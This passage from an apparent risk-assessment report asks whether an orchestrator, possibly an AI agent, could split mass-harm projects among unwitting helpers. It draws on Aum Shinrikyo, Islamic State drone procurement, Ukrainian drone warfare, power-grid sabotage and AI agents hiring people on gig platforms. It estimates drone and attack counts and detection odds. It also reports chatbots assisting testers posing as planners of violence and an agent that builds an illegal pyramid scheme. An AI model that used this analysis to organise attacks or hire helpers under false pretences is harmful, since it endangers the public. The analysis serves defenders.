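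An earlier police action had the opposite effect and set back both weapons programmes by more than a year. In the autumn of 1990, officers arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The leaders thought that a raid was coming, dismantled their chemical and biological facilities and did not resume serious work until 1992. The sect's fear of discovery largely caused the delay, and Danzig calls such paranoia an important disruptive factor. Unlike in 1995, the sect did not yet have a working weapon to use in reply.

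### What insiders did and what outsiders did

About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the attacks and other serious crimes. Some of the sect's most senior members drove the trucks that carried equipment. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, and Bleek thinks many of them probably did not know what they were helping to make.

The sect therefore did split up its work, but mostly among its own followers. They had accepted Asahara as their guru and were used to following instructions without explanation. They had much less freedom than a hired technician to complain to a union or a spouse about a strange smell at work, or to look for another job, and many had probably learned to distrust the people they might have told.

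Outsiders mainly supplied goods that many customers buy, while the sect carried out the telltale steps itself. According to CNAS, the sect could buy what its chemists needed on the open market, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* reported that an office in New York had tried to obtain high-tech equipment and software. None of these accounts describes an outside company unknowingly making a nerve agent for the sect.

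Keeping the work inside the sect meant that fewer people could give it away, but it also limited the skills available. CNAS reports that the leaders often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara. An orchestrator who relied on a small loyal group would face the same problem, and strangers might exaggerate too if they were paid by results.

Shared crimes helped hold the inner circle together, because members who had taken part could hardly go to the police without incriminating themselves. In 1989, members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and later that year they murdered the missing lawyer and his family. The secret still leaked, through a follower's tip and through anonymous letters that journalists began receiving in the autumn of 1994. The letters blamed the sect for the Matsumoto attack, and their writer seemed to know chemistry and have inside knowledge.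 Grimes's figures, which imply almost no risk of a leak from a dozen accomplices, would not have predicted this.

### Can strangers learn from failure?

Aum's members learned practical skills by trial and error, and they kept going through accidents and failed attacks. Dividing the work among strangers would interfere with this learning, because the people present at a failure learn the most from it.

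An invented example shows how much learning between attempts could matter. Suppose a team's first attempt at a difficult task has a 2 per cent chance of success, and the chance rises by two percentage points with each further attempt. After ten attempts, the team has about a 69 per cent chance of having succeeded at least once. If ten contractors each make one attempt without learning from the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 18 per cent.

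The orchestrator could collect reports from all ten and pass on what they had learned. This would help with anything that people can write down, but the Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk had detailed instructions and still needed visits from the original team. A contractor who doesn't know the purpose may also be unable to tell whether an attempt failed. Laboratory trials with novices are a more direct test than this history of how far an AI adviser could make up for missing practice.

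The most serious objection to drawing comfort from Aum's failures is that another project could hire people who already have the skill. The sect was short of experienced people, perhaps partly because it did the work itself, and a project that used established laboratories would not have to start from nothing. But the experience that lets specialists do the work also helps them recognise it, as Johan Meyer did in Khan's network. A microbiologist with years of practice would be harder to deceive than a follower in a commune, although she might still misread a task that resembled ordinary research.

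By this test, chemistry looks easier to divide among strangers, since a trained person can learn more of it from a written procedure. But Aum's chemical work was also easier for outsiders to detect, through purchases, fumes and residue in the soil. The biological work depended more on a team that stayed together, and the police overlooked it even when neighbours complained.

### One sect in the 1990s

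These conclusions rest on one very unusual group, and Bleek warns against generalising from it. Few private organisations have had as much money as Aum, and fewer have had thousands of followers willing to work without asking questions. A similar group that gave up after its first failures might never have attracted a study.

Conditions outside such a group have also changed. Aum bought its ingredients before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and introduced its system of declarations. Police forces that remember Matsumoto would probably take a complaint about strange fumes more seriously. However, Aum had to convert people before they would work for it, which took years and angered many of their relatives. An orchestrator who hired contractors online would leave fewer relatives to complain, but would have nobody as willing as Asahara's followers to spend years on work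 that kept failing.

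## Conflict records: drones built from consumer parts

A group that wants armed drones can buy most of what it needs from shops, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had to build a plant to make its nerve agent. Companies sell airframes, motors, cameras and radios to farmers, surveyors, film-makers and hobbyists, and an order for these parts looks much the same whoever places it. Fighters have used such drones in many thousands of attacks, but there are only a few well-documented cases of the other routes.

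The main exception is the explosive. Without one, a small drone can do little more than film, and a hobbyist has no reason to buy explosives.

### How Islamic State bought its drones

Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017, ran one of the first large drone campaigns by a non-state group. In *The Islamic State and Drones*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, Rassler (2018) counted at least 16 companies in at least seven countries that had sold the group drones or related parts. In October 2016, one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers. By the spring of 2017, the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month.

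One of Islamic State's buyers was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi businessman whose British company sold electronic tills to restaurants. In 2014 and 2015, he and his associates ordered aircraft parts and surveillance equipment from Western suppliers, sometimes under invented names. On one day in March 2015, Sujan placed 12 identical orders for drone parts with one company, spending more than $16,000 in total. A hobbyist might have placed any one of those orders, but the seller could see all 12 and that they were going to a Turkish city about an hour's drive from territory the group controlled.

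Complete drones were harder to trace. In *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020), Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, reports examining 28 small drones that Iraqi forces had captured. It traced seven to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan. The Singapore distributor had sold one of the seven in a batch of 150 to a company in Dubai. That company said it had sold its drones individually to shop customers and kept no record of who bought which, so the investigators could not trace the drone further.

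Islamic State got the ingredients for its explosives differently from its drones. Retail customers in many places had bought the drones, which made the sales hard to tell apart from ordinary purchases. A few buyers near the Turkish border had ordered the explosive ingredients by the tonne, and those orders left sales records that stood out.

### Explosives as the telltale component

The ingredients have civilian uses, so a large order for them is an aggregate signature and may have an innocent explanation. The telltale step is making or obtaining a finished explosive or an initiator, the small device that sets one off. Mines and quarries use both, but someone who received them together with a drone would be unlikely to believe the drone was for photographing crops.

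Stratfor's 2018 *When Drones Attack* predicted that the difficulty of getting military munitions, or making substitutes, would limit attacks by non-state groups. Islamic State overcame this difficulty by capturing territory. Rassler calls that territory a critical enabling factor because it came with factories, manufacturing equipment and stocks of explosives. The group therefore didn't need an outside workshop to make its bombs. Like Aum, it bought ordinary goods from strangers and had its own members do the work that would have raised suspicion.

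Holding territory also gave the group somewhere to practise. Iraqi forces in Mosul found standard forms on which its drone operators had ticked the type of mission and recorded how it went. Fighters had filled in some of these forms during 2015, about a year before the deaths of the two Kurdish soldiers. Practice flights would attract little attention in most countries, but repeated explosions would probably be noticed.

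### Purchases that led to the network

Conflict Armament Research investigators asked an Istanbul chemical distributor for its customer list. The distributor noticed one odd sale, six tonnes of an industrial material to a small mobile phone shop that had never ordered before and never did again. Sujan had told several suppliers to send his aircraft parts to the same shop's address, so an order connected with explosives led the investigators to the people receiving the drone parts.

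The discovery came years too late to stop the deliveries. Turkish police had already arrested the shop's owner and six other men in July 2015, after watching them for four months. One of the owner's brothers, who spent 17 months in prison, told the investigators that the shop had never sold anything to Islamic State. Conflict Armament Research does not accuse the shop of knowingly helping the group.

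Some sellers also stopped deals themselves. One company cancelled an order for ten surveillance detectors because the delivery address did not match the buyer's payment account. In another case, a British front company hired contractors in North America and Asia to develop a camera system to track flying objects. Islamic State may have wanted it for shooting down aircraft, but the company said it was for tracking weather balloons and later mentioned monitoring farmland. Its staff avoided video calls, and an unrelated car-hire firm in Istanbul paid one of the bills. Some contractors became suspicious and ended their contracts early, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone finished the system.

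This is one of the closest historical parallels to an AI orchestrator that hires specialists online. The contractors never met their client and had a plausible description of the job. The company's identity and intentions made some of them suspicious.

Other parts of the network came to light through its payments. In December 2015, American agents in Maryland arrested a man who had received more than $8,000 from the network to carry out an attack in the United States. He had not bought any drones, but evidence at his trial showed many of Sujan's purchases. Sujan had died in an air strike the day before the arrest. British and Bangladeshi police arrested some of Sujan's associates that month, and more arrests followed in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark in 2017.

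Mike Lewis, a Conflict Armament Research investigator, argued that finding the buyers sooner could have disrupted the supply chains much earlier, according to Modern Ghana's *Islamic State terrorists used Nazi technology to produce devastating weapons*. He is probably right about the bulk buyers, since there were so few. But hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were, and a busy distributor who received a six-tonne order may have seen only a new customer with money.

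### Ukraine's millions of drones

The war in Ukraine has shown what small drones can do in far larger numbers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine produced 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) reports that officials have since raised the plan for 2026 to 10 million.

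Much of Ukraine's drone industry began with consumer goods and volunteers. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), an analysis by a Polish research institute, says that Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024. Early in the full-scale war, volunteers also raised money and assembled drones in home workshops. Their work shows that amateurs in scattered places can build usable drones, but Ukraine's drone forces ended up with more than 250 models of uneven quality, and the government eventually made suppliers certify their products. The volunteers knew what they were building and wanted to help, so they are poor evidence of what unwitting contractors would do.

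Ukraine's defence minister claimed that drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025 and killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026). He said video confirmed every strike. These are a government's claims about its enemy's losses, and drone units have a reason to overcount because they earn points for hits. OSW estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of strikes by first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, fail to destroy their target.

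### The strike of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones launched from lorries. It first claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Euromaidan Press' *Russian Easter vodka binges delayed Ukraine’s covert bomber-killing drone strike, SBU reveals* (2025) reports a later count of 31 hit and 21 destroyed, or roughly one aircraft hit for every four drones. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites Ukrainian estimates of up to $7 billion in damage from an attack that cost a small fraction of that.

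The operation divided the work among many people but kept much of the control central. Forces News, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes 18 months of preparation in which a couple inside Russia bought vehicles and recruited lorry drivers, while the Security Service of Ukraine secretly screened each driver for links to Russian intelligence. The service says that only a few people knew the detailed plan and that its best drone operators carried it out. The drivers, who knew nothing about their cargo according to Ukraine's president, delayed the attack by a month because they were drinking over Easter.

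This strike is strong evidence that a secret group can prepare a large drone attack on enemy territory without being caught. It is weaker evidence about private groups, because the service could arm the drones in Ukraine or draw on Ukrainian weapons stocks without worrying that a supplier would call the police. Ukraine's president said the operation used only Ukrainian-made weapons, so the parts that would have revealed the plan came from a state that wanted the attack to succeed.

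The strike damaged aircraft and killed few people, if any. Drones can cause enormous losses when a few machines are worth billions, and they might threaten power systems for the same reason, but these harms are different in kind from thousands of deaths.

### Incidents of 2026

Non-state armed groups now use small drones regularly. Colombia's government recorded 418 drone attacks between April 2024 and February 2026, according to The Bogotá Post's *Drone attack on home in Colombia kills three, injures one*. In the attack it describes, a drone dropped a mortar shell on a house in the mining town of Segovia, killing a woman and two of her adult children. Officials did not know whether the operators had meant to hit the house. The rate of attacks has also risen, according to the title of Dominican Republic Post's *Drone attacks by Colombian armed groups more than double in early 2026* (2026).

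*What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a worldwide increase since early 2024 in deliberate killings of civilians with cheap, short-range drones. Greenwood's public database of such attacks comes with a warning that it is incomplete and that nobody has fully validated the incidents, so it is better evidence of how widely the practice has spread than of how many people have died.

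United Nations monitors provide firmer numbers for Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 87 civilians and injured 475 in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026). At that rate, a large army would take nearly two years to kill 2,000 civilians with such drones, although it aims most of its drones at soldiers.

AP's *Ataques con drones matan a 8 civiles en Kordofán del Norte, Sudán* reports that the United Nations attributes 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in the first four months of 2026 to drones. This shows that drones can kill many people in a war, but it is weak evidence about drones built from shop-bought parts, because the figure does not separate consumer drones from larger military aircraft and both sides are substantial armed forces.

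### How many drones mass harm would take

Ukraine's forces received 3 million first-person-view drones in 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). Dividing that by the 240,000 casualties Ukraine reported gives a rough estimate of 12 or 13 drones for each soldier killed or seriously injured. If we assume a third of those casualties died, each death took about 38 drones. The table compares that rate with two more favourable to an attacker, using 2,000 deaths as the lower limit of mass harm.

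| Assumption | Drones for 2,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| The rate implied by Ukraine's figures for 2025 | 75,000 |
| Every drone kills one person | 2,000 |
| Every drone kills three people, as in Segovia | About 670 |

The first row may be too high for an attack on civilians, because soldiers take cover and many of the drones were aimed at vehicles and guns. It may also be too low, because it is based on Ukraine's own claims of success. The last row is hardly realistic, because it is based on an unusually deadly attack, not a typical one.

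Islamic State's record is closer to the first row. Military officials believed that its drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people. If it carried out only 180 attacks during its three busiest months and killed 15 people, it averaged one death per 12 attacks, and would have needed 24,000 attacks to kill 2,000 people. The official toll may well be too low, since a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten people a day with drone injuries. Even if the true toll was ten times higher, the campaign fell far short of mass harm.

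An order for 75,000 drones would be conspicuous almost anywhere. The Singapore distributor said it was selling about 100 a month to the company in Dubai at the peak of demand. At that rate, 75,000 drones would take more than 60 years to supply, and 2,000 would take 20 months. A few legitimate customers buy drones by the thousand, so a seller could reasonably ask what the buyer's business was and whether it existed. Many small purchases would be harder to connect, as the untraceable drones from Iraq show, but someone would still have to store, test and maintain all the drones.

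That many drones also need at least as many explosive charges if each flies once. A warehouse holding two thousand drones might belong to an unusual business, but if the drones were armed, anyone working there would know that it did not.

### Autonomy and falling prices

These estimates are based on drones that mostly needed a pilot and often missed. *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that innovations from the war in Ukraine are making it easier for violent groups to attack in larger numbers, faster and from further away. OSW reports that Ukrainian engineers have been developing software that lets a drone follow a target by itself, and groups of drones that coordinate without human input. In October 2025, OSW judged that the technology still needed work before wide use, but drone technology can change a lot in a year.

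Autonomy could matter more than price. If better guidance moved an attacker from the table's first row to its second, the attacker would need 97 per cent fewer drones and far fewer trained pilots, which would remove two of the aggregate signs.

Cheaper drones would help less. OSW reports that Ukraine contracted for 1.6 million drones in 2024 at a cost of 114 billion hryvnias, or about $1,700 each. At that price, 75,000 drones would cost nearly $130 million and 2,000 would cost about $3.4 million. A group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could have paid for either number. A tenfold fall in price would let poorer groups try, but the attack would still need the same number of drones and explosive charges.

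So the route may become much easier except for the explosives and initiators, which were already the hardest part. Defenders who expect autonomous drones have more reason to watch for those materials, because they will notice less from the drones themselves. These estimates would not apply if a group loaded its drones with a chemical or biological agent instead, and the telltale steps would then be those of making the agent.

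### Groups without a state's protection

Most of the people in these records had an army, a government or captured territory to protect them. Islamic State's drone campaign shrank along with its territory. Reported sightings fell to seven in September 2017, after a spring in which the group had sometimes flown dozens of drones in a day. American and allied forces had also been attacking its drone engineers, operators and suppliers, so losing territory was not the only cause. A group hiding in an ordinary city would have no territory to protect it, and would have to make or store its explosives among neighbours and within reach of the police.

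Battlefield records cannot show how often such a group would be caught, because they cover only attacks that happened and leave out plots that police stopped by finding the explosives. Colombia's armed groups resemble a private group more than Ukraine does, but they operate in a long internal conflict where mortar shells already circulate. The strongest evidence against expecting early discovery is still the June 2025 attack, which stayed secret inside Russia for 18 months. But it had a state's weapons and intelligence service behind it, and it used 117 drones, about a seventeenth of the 2,000 needed if every drone killed someone.

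## Incident records: attacks on electricity and other infrastructure

Ukraine had to bring explosives to the Russian air bases it struck in June 2025. Someone who wants to cut off a town's electricity may not need anything so dangerous, because the town depends on the supply and the harm comes from losing it. The same is true of water, heating and telephones. An attacker may therefore buy little that a seller would question, so control lists and watchful suppliers, which are very important for stopping a nuclear project, do little to help defenders here.

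### Where the warning signs are

The steps that reveal the plan come after the purchases, when somebody has to study the site, get close to it or inside it, and then damage it. Studying a site can look innocent, since surveyors, maintenance firms and birdwatchers also spend time near such places, and a person paid to take photographs might never learn why. Entry is harder to explain, because anyone who sees a stranger inside the fence before dawn has a reason to call the police, and the stranger knows he shouldn't be there. Nobody could mistake the damage itself, such as setting fire to a power supply, for ordinary work.

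An orchestrator therefore can't give the last step to an unwitting contractor, but he could still hide the size of the plan. A person who agrees to damage one site knows he is committing a crime, but may not know that others are about to do the same elsewhere.

### Attackers and investigators

Some attackers have had very small aims. In December 2026, a man pleaded guilty to damaging eight electricity substations in Washington and Oregon in 2022 and 2023. According to KIRO 7's *Former Tacoma resident pleads guilty in string of power substation attacks* (2026), he had conspired with others, and a federal prosecutor said it was his office's second case in which defendants hoped to cut the power to burgle businesses.

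If burglars will do this, an orchestrator would not need helpers who want a regional blackout. His helpers would also be unlikely to report a job that could send them to prison. But they might not stay free for long. The man in this case was already serving a sentence for another offence, and any co-conspirator could have testified against him.

Attackers with wider aims may take longer to prepare. The New Republic's *Four Washington Power Substations Attacked, Knocking Out Power for 14,000+* describes three alleged white supremacists who spent years discussing how to start a race war and pleaded guilty in February 2022 to plotting attacks on substations. The article also cites documents showing 101 reported attacks on the American grid in the first eight months of 2022, compared with 97 in all of 2021. At that rate, there would be about 150 in a full year.

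An attack can also go wrong in a way that identifies the attacker. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* reports that a man in Arizona suffered severe burns in a June 2026 explosion that prosecutors say he caused. His trial is due to begin in March 2027.

In Germany, most of the recent attackers seem to have had political motives, and some have announced them. After an arson attack cut power to part of Berlin on 3 January 2026, a group claimed responsibility and said its target was "the fossil fuel economy", according to DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026). Investigators made little visible progress for months, but *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) cites a newspaper report that federal police had identified suspects by July.

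The same report says that investigators had found four suspects in an earlier attack on Berlin's supply, in September 2025. Police searched homes and other premises in four places in March 2026. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *GdP will Fußfesseln für linksextreme Saboteure* (2026) reports that the four were still free in September 2026 while a court considered complaints about the searches. The January attack took place while police were already investigating the September 2025 one.

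A letter claiming responsibility can help the police. In early September 2026, they arrested a 48-year-old man on suspicion of attacking power lines in three German states. Germany's interior minister said that letters about these attacks contained details only the attacker would know, according to dpa-AFX's *Verdächtiger vor BGH-Richter* (2026). Prosecutors think he wanted to cause widespread outages. dpa-AFX's *Berlin* (2026) reports that a previously unknown group claimed another arson attack in Berlin a month later. But an orchestrator who wanted only to do harm would have no reason to write such a letter, so defenders can't count on getting one.

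The effects of these attacks were well short of mass harm:

| Attack | Effect |
|---|---|
| Washington state, Christmas Day 2022 | More than 14,000 customers lost power |
| North Carolina, 2022 | Residents had no power for four days |
| Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 households and businesses lost power for a time; damage of up to €70 million |
| Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,400 households lost power, some for around 100 hours |
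| Arizona, June 2026 | $148,000 of damage; no reported outage |
| Berlin, October 2026 | 19 businesses needed emergency power |

### Four days without power in Berlin

The January attack left more than 100,000 people, about 3 per cent of Berlin's population, without electricity in snow and frost. These figures come from *Resilienz in Berlin* (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues, June 2026), the report of a commission appointed by the mayor. The warning came too late to prevent anything. The first lines failed at 5:44 a.m., and the fire brigade sent out its first crews at 6:12.

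Engineers began work on temporary lines the same day and had rerouted power to two hospitals by the evening. In reply to a question from Brousek (2026), in *Krisenmanagement des Senats bei Stromausfall II*, the city government said that about 7,000 households had power again within 22 hours, 27,200 were still waiting on the third evening, and nearly everyone had it back by the afternoon of the fifth day. Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026) describes the outage as the longest in Berlin since the Second World War. The temporary connections were enough to end it before the permanent repairs were finished.

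The commission reported no injuries, but the city government told Brousek that it keeps no separate statistics on harm from the cold because nobody is required to report it. Deaths in a longer outage might be hard to count for the same reason, since a frail person who dies in a cold flat may be recorded only as a heart patient.

### Attacks through computer networks

A hacker doesn't have to enter the site, so only the people who monitor the operator's computers are likely to notice him. In the best-known case, in December 2015, hackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to roughly 225,000 customers. Staff went out and restored it by hand within hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

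Engineers had little damaged equipment to replace in that case, so the outage was much shorter than Berlin's, although it affected more customers. Attackers can keep their preparation hidden for far longer than the outage lasts. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a years-long campaign that reached American power companies and the Department of Energy. Such access is worrying, but attackers would need to do much more to cause a blackout.

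### Ukraine's electricity supply under attack

Russia's war on Ukraine shows how much force it takes to keep a large population short of electricity. A study by the research project Green Deal Ukraine counted 5,796 strikes by February 2026, according to UA.NEWS's *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. If the count begins with the full-scale invasion of February 2022, that is about four a day for four years. Russia had attacked every power plant in the country by January 2026, according to the energy minister in 24 часа's *Енергийният министър на Украйна*.

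*Ukraińska energetyka po najtrudniejszej zimie od wybuchu wojny*, an opinion article published by Rzeczpospolita in April 2026, reports that Ukraine's generating capacity fell from 38 gigawatts in 2021 to 12 by the middle of 2024. Repairs raised it to an estimated 17.6 gigawatts before the winter of 2025–26, but new attacks then pushed it below 10. Green Deal Ukraine puts that winter's low point slightly higher, at 10.5 to 12 gigawatts. By either estimate, Ukraine could generate little more than half of the 18 gigawatts it needed at peak times.

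The grid kept working anyway. Ukraine imported up to 2 gigawatts and rationed power through planned outages. By April, officials reported a shortfall of only 1 gigawatt between raids, partly because people use less electricity in spring and solar panels produce more.

From December 2025 to May 2026, emergency outages in Ukraine affected millions of people, according to a United Nations human rights office report cited in Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*. Hundreds of thousands had no heat or hot water for weeks while temperatures fell below minus 20 degrees. In January, the European Union sent 447 generators to help more than a million people without power, heat or water, according to Το Βήμα's *Ουκρανία* (2026). The head of Ukraine's largest private energy company said the country was nearing a "humanitarian catastrophe".

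Weeks without heating in such cold arguably amount to mass harm, because a large population lost a service it needed to live. None of these accounts gives a death toll for the outages themselves, so it is unclear from them whether the outages met the other test, thousands of deaths.

The campaign has continued. Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii* reports that attacks on one night in October 2026 cut off at least 550,000 families, and that hours-long air-raid alerts were slowing repairs. The World Bank estimates that rebuilding the energy sector will cost about $91 billion over the long term.

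An attack on infrastructure can cause mass harm, but the clearest case, Russia's attacks on Ukraine, required an army with missiles and drones that could strike for years. Russia also had no need to hide, because Ukraine's police could not arrest the people launching the missiles. A secret group would have to hide, since an arrest might end its campaign.

### How many attacks a lasting outage would take

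A rough formula shows why a local outage doesn't easily become a lasting one over a large area. On average,

people without power = attacks per day × people cut off by each attack × days needed for repair

The January attack in Berlin cut power to about 100,000 people for up to roughly four days. Keeping three million people without power would take 7.5 attacks of that size every day, or about 2,700 a year. The real number would be higher, because many of the Berlin households got their power back much sooner.

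That is comparable to Russia's campaign. Ukraine's energy ministry counted 116 attacks on the energy, oil and gas sectors in one week of November 2026, or nearly 17 a day, according to Outlook India. The comparison is loose because a missile and an arson attack do different amounts of damage.

A secret group could hardly sustain 225 attacks a month. It would need people in many places who could study sites, travel to them and get in. The pattern of outages would also be impossible to miss. If each attack had even a 2 per cent chance of leading the police to the organiser, he would have about a 1 per cent chance of getting through the month without being found.

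Fragmentation would keep a captured saboteur from revealing the other sites, but the 2 per cent figure would change after the first few attacks, because operators would post guards, neighbours would report strangers, and the police would compare cases they might otherwise treat as separate burglaries.

He might try to avoid this by carrying out all the attacks on one morning. If each attack cut off 3 per cent of Berlin and the effects added up, he would need about 33 to black out the whole city. If each team's preparations had a 10 per cent chance of alerting somebody, all 33 would escape notice only about 3 per cent of the time. Engineers would also start repairs that day, although they would have far more to do than in January.

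### Cascades and scarce equipment

The combined effect of several attacks may be greater than the sum of their separate effects. Broemme and colleagues warn against treating the January outage as a small-scale model of a citywide crisis. When electricity fails, heating, water and telephones soon fail too. Gas or district heating still reached almost every house in the blacked-out area, but most residents had no electricity to run their heating systems. A failure in one part of a grid can also overload other parts. An attacker might therefore need far fewer than 33 attacks, and the emergency services would have to deal with several crises at once.

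But a cascade can spread an outage without making it last longer. Operators can restart undamaged equipment, perhaps within hours or days, but they have to repair or replace whatever the attacker destroyed. How long the loss lasts therefore depends largely on how quickly they can get replacements.

Pessimists have the better evidence on repair times. The Green Deal Ukraine study found that critical equipment was scarce and slow to make and deliver, and its interviewees estimated that critical sites lacked 25 to 30 per cent of the staff they needed. Under the formula, if a repair took 40 days instead of four, an attacker could have the same effect with a tenth as many attacks. That would be 0.75 a day instead of 7.5, or still about 270 a year.

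Ukraine has also had help that might not be available everywhere. The European Union has sent it nearly 10,000 generators since the invasion began, and Lithuania gave it an entire power station. If several neighbouring countries lost power at once, each would have less to spare for the others. But to cause that, an attacker would have to prepare in several countries, where more police forces and operators might notice him.

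Defenders can also speed up repairs, which may be easier than guarding every site. The study attributes Ukraine's endurance to equipment reserves and fast repairs as well as physical protection. In Berlin, even a small backup supply could have kept many home heating systems running. By 2029, Broemme and colleagues want everyone affected by a crisis in the city to be able to maintain their core functions for ten days without outside help, more than twice the length of the January outage.

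## Trials and incidents with AI systems

Humans organised every project described so far, from Khan's centrifuge orders to the arson attacks in Berlin. An AI system that took over the organiser's job would have to make a plan, hire people to carry it out, supervise them and correct failures. There is good evidence that AI systems can plan, some evidence that they can hire, and much less evidence that they can supervise or correct physical work.

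### Planning

AI agents routinely divide a goal into smaller tasks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes research systems that break up a problem, choose software tools, check the results so far and change the plan if they find an error. Such a system could almost certainly produce a list like Krook's five errands. But a person could write that list in a few minutes, so this ability adds little by itself.

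Plans for physical work are harder to check than computer programs. An agent can run a program it has written and often see within seconds whether it fails, but a mistake in an engineering drawing may stay hidden until somebody has made the part and tried to fit it.

Krook cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN. The testers posed as people planning violence and asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their replies. The results are worrying, but answering questions is a much smaller job than managing a project.

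### Hiring through RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. Its founder claims on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that it reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue, or four cents per user, within two weeks. The site now displays more than 800,000 profiles, but Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that this number does not show how many people have earned anything.

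*La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (iProfesional, 2026) reports paid tasks in Budapest, for $70, and in Porto, for 9 euros, on a platform where AI agents can hire people. A photograph in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) shows the Budapest worker in the city centre, holding a sign saying that an AI had hired him. Pérez Colomé calls the platform's success symbolic for now. Other workers complained that they had not been paid.

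It is often unclear whether an AI system did the hiring. According to iProfesional, the founder told reporters that most listings come from people who run or use AI agents, and four workers said no AI had hired them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent on the platform usually works for a company or developer who connected it. Under the platform's terms, that client is responsible for the agent's actions and must pay the workers.

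Two studies examined the listings themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar collected a set of listings two weeks after the launch. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), people read and classified a larger set in May.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Mehta and Deshkumar | YeckehZaare |
| Task listings | 303 | 779 |
| Possible sign of an AI agent | 99 came through channels meant for software | 72 carried an "agent" or "bot" label |
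| Already cancelled | 50 | 404 |

The two studies used different signs that an agent had posted a listing, so the third row does not show that agents became less common. Neither sign is reliable. A person can post through a software channel, and in February the platform labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software. YeckehZaare warns that the labels cannot show who designed or controlled a task.

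Nearly half of the listings in May asked for physical action. The share was 75 per cent among listings labelled agent or bot and 45 per cent among those labelled human. Agents may turn to people mainly for what software can't do, but a few clients could also account for most of the difference, because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork.

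A listing also doesn't mean that anyone took the job. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had not filled any places. Their figures are inconsistent about how many of the 12,049 advertised places were filled overall, but the share was between about 1 and 2.5 per cent. One of the researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, but never heard back.

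Two similar marketplaces were almost empty. YeckehZaare searched them in May and found one listing on the first and none on the second. In August the first had no open listings and the second had four.

These studies show that software can advertise physical jobs, and the press reports show that some people have been paid for jobs on the platform. No account describes an agent assembling a working team there for a project of any size. An orchestrator could use ordinary freelance platforms, which have far more real business, so the weakness of one new marketplace offers little protection.

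### The AI criminal mastermind

Krook's argument about AI criminals mainly concerns who would be held responsible for the crime. The strangers whom the AI agent hires may not be guilty, because they don't know they are helping to commit a crime. A court can't convict the AI system, because it is not a legal person. The person who started the agent may have asked only for something lawful.

In one scenario from the paper covered in Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent builds an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people to set up a company, arrange the finances and hold meetings, and the user is horrified to find out. The article counts 20 combinations of actor and scenario in the paper. Nine create no criminal liability, and ten create it only if the person had a particular state of mind,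 such as knowledge or recklessness. The remaining one is the user who deliberately asks for a crime.

The legal gap may be narrower than this suggests. Courts have long dealt with people who hire others and ignore how the job gets done. A user who escaped prosecution might still have to compensate the victims, and some criminal laws cover serious negligence.

For physical danger, the more important objection is that contractors would often notice that something was wrong. Human criminals have always been able to hire helpers under false pretences, and they sometimes do, but this has not become a standard way to commit elaborate crimes. One explanation is that such crimes are hard to complete unless some of the helpers understand what they are doing.

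Criminals may also rarely do this because writing to a hundred strangers, answering their questions and keeping the cover stories consistent is a lot of work for one person. An AI system could remove that obstacle, but making the correspondence easier would change little if the reason is instead that helpers find out.

The historical cases suggest that both explanations are right, but for different kinds of work. The lorry driver who carried parts of Iraq's supergun apparently had no idea what they were, and a better-organised employer could have hired many more like him. Johan Meyer recognised an enrichment system because he had worked on one, and more correspondence would not have prevented that. He kept quiet anyway, so an orchestrator may be able to continue even after a contractor recognises the project, if the contractor wants the money.

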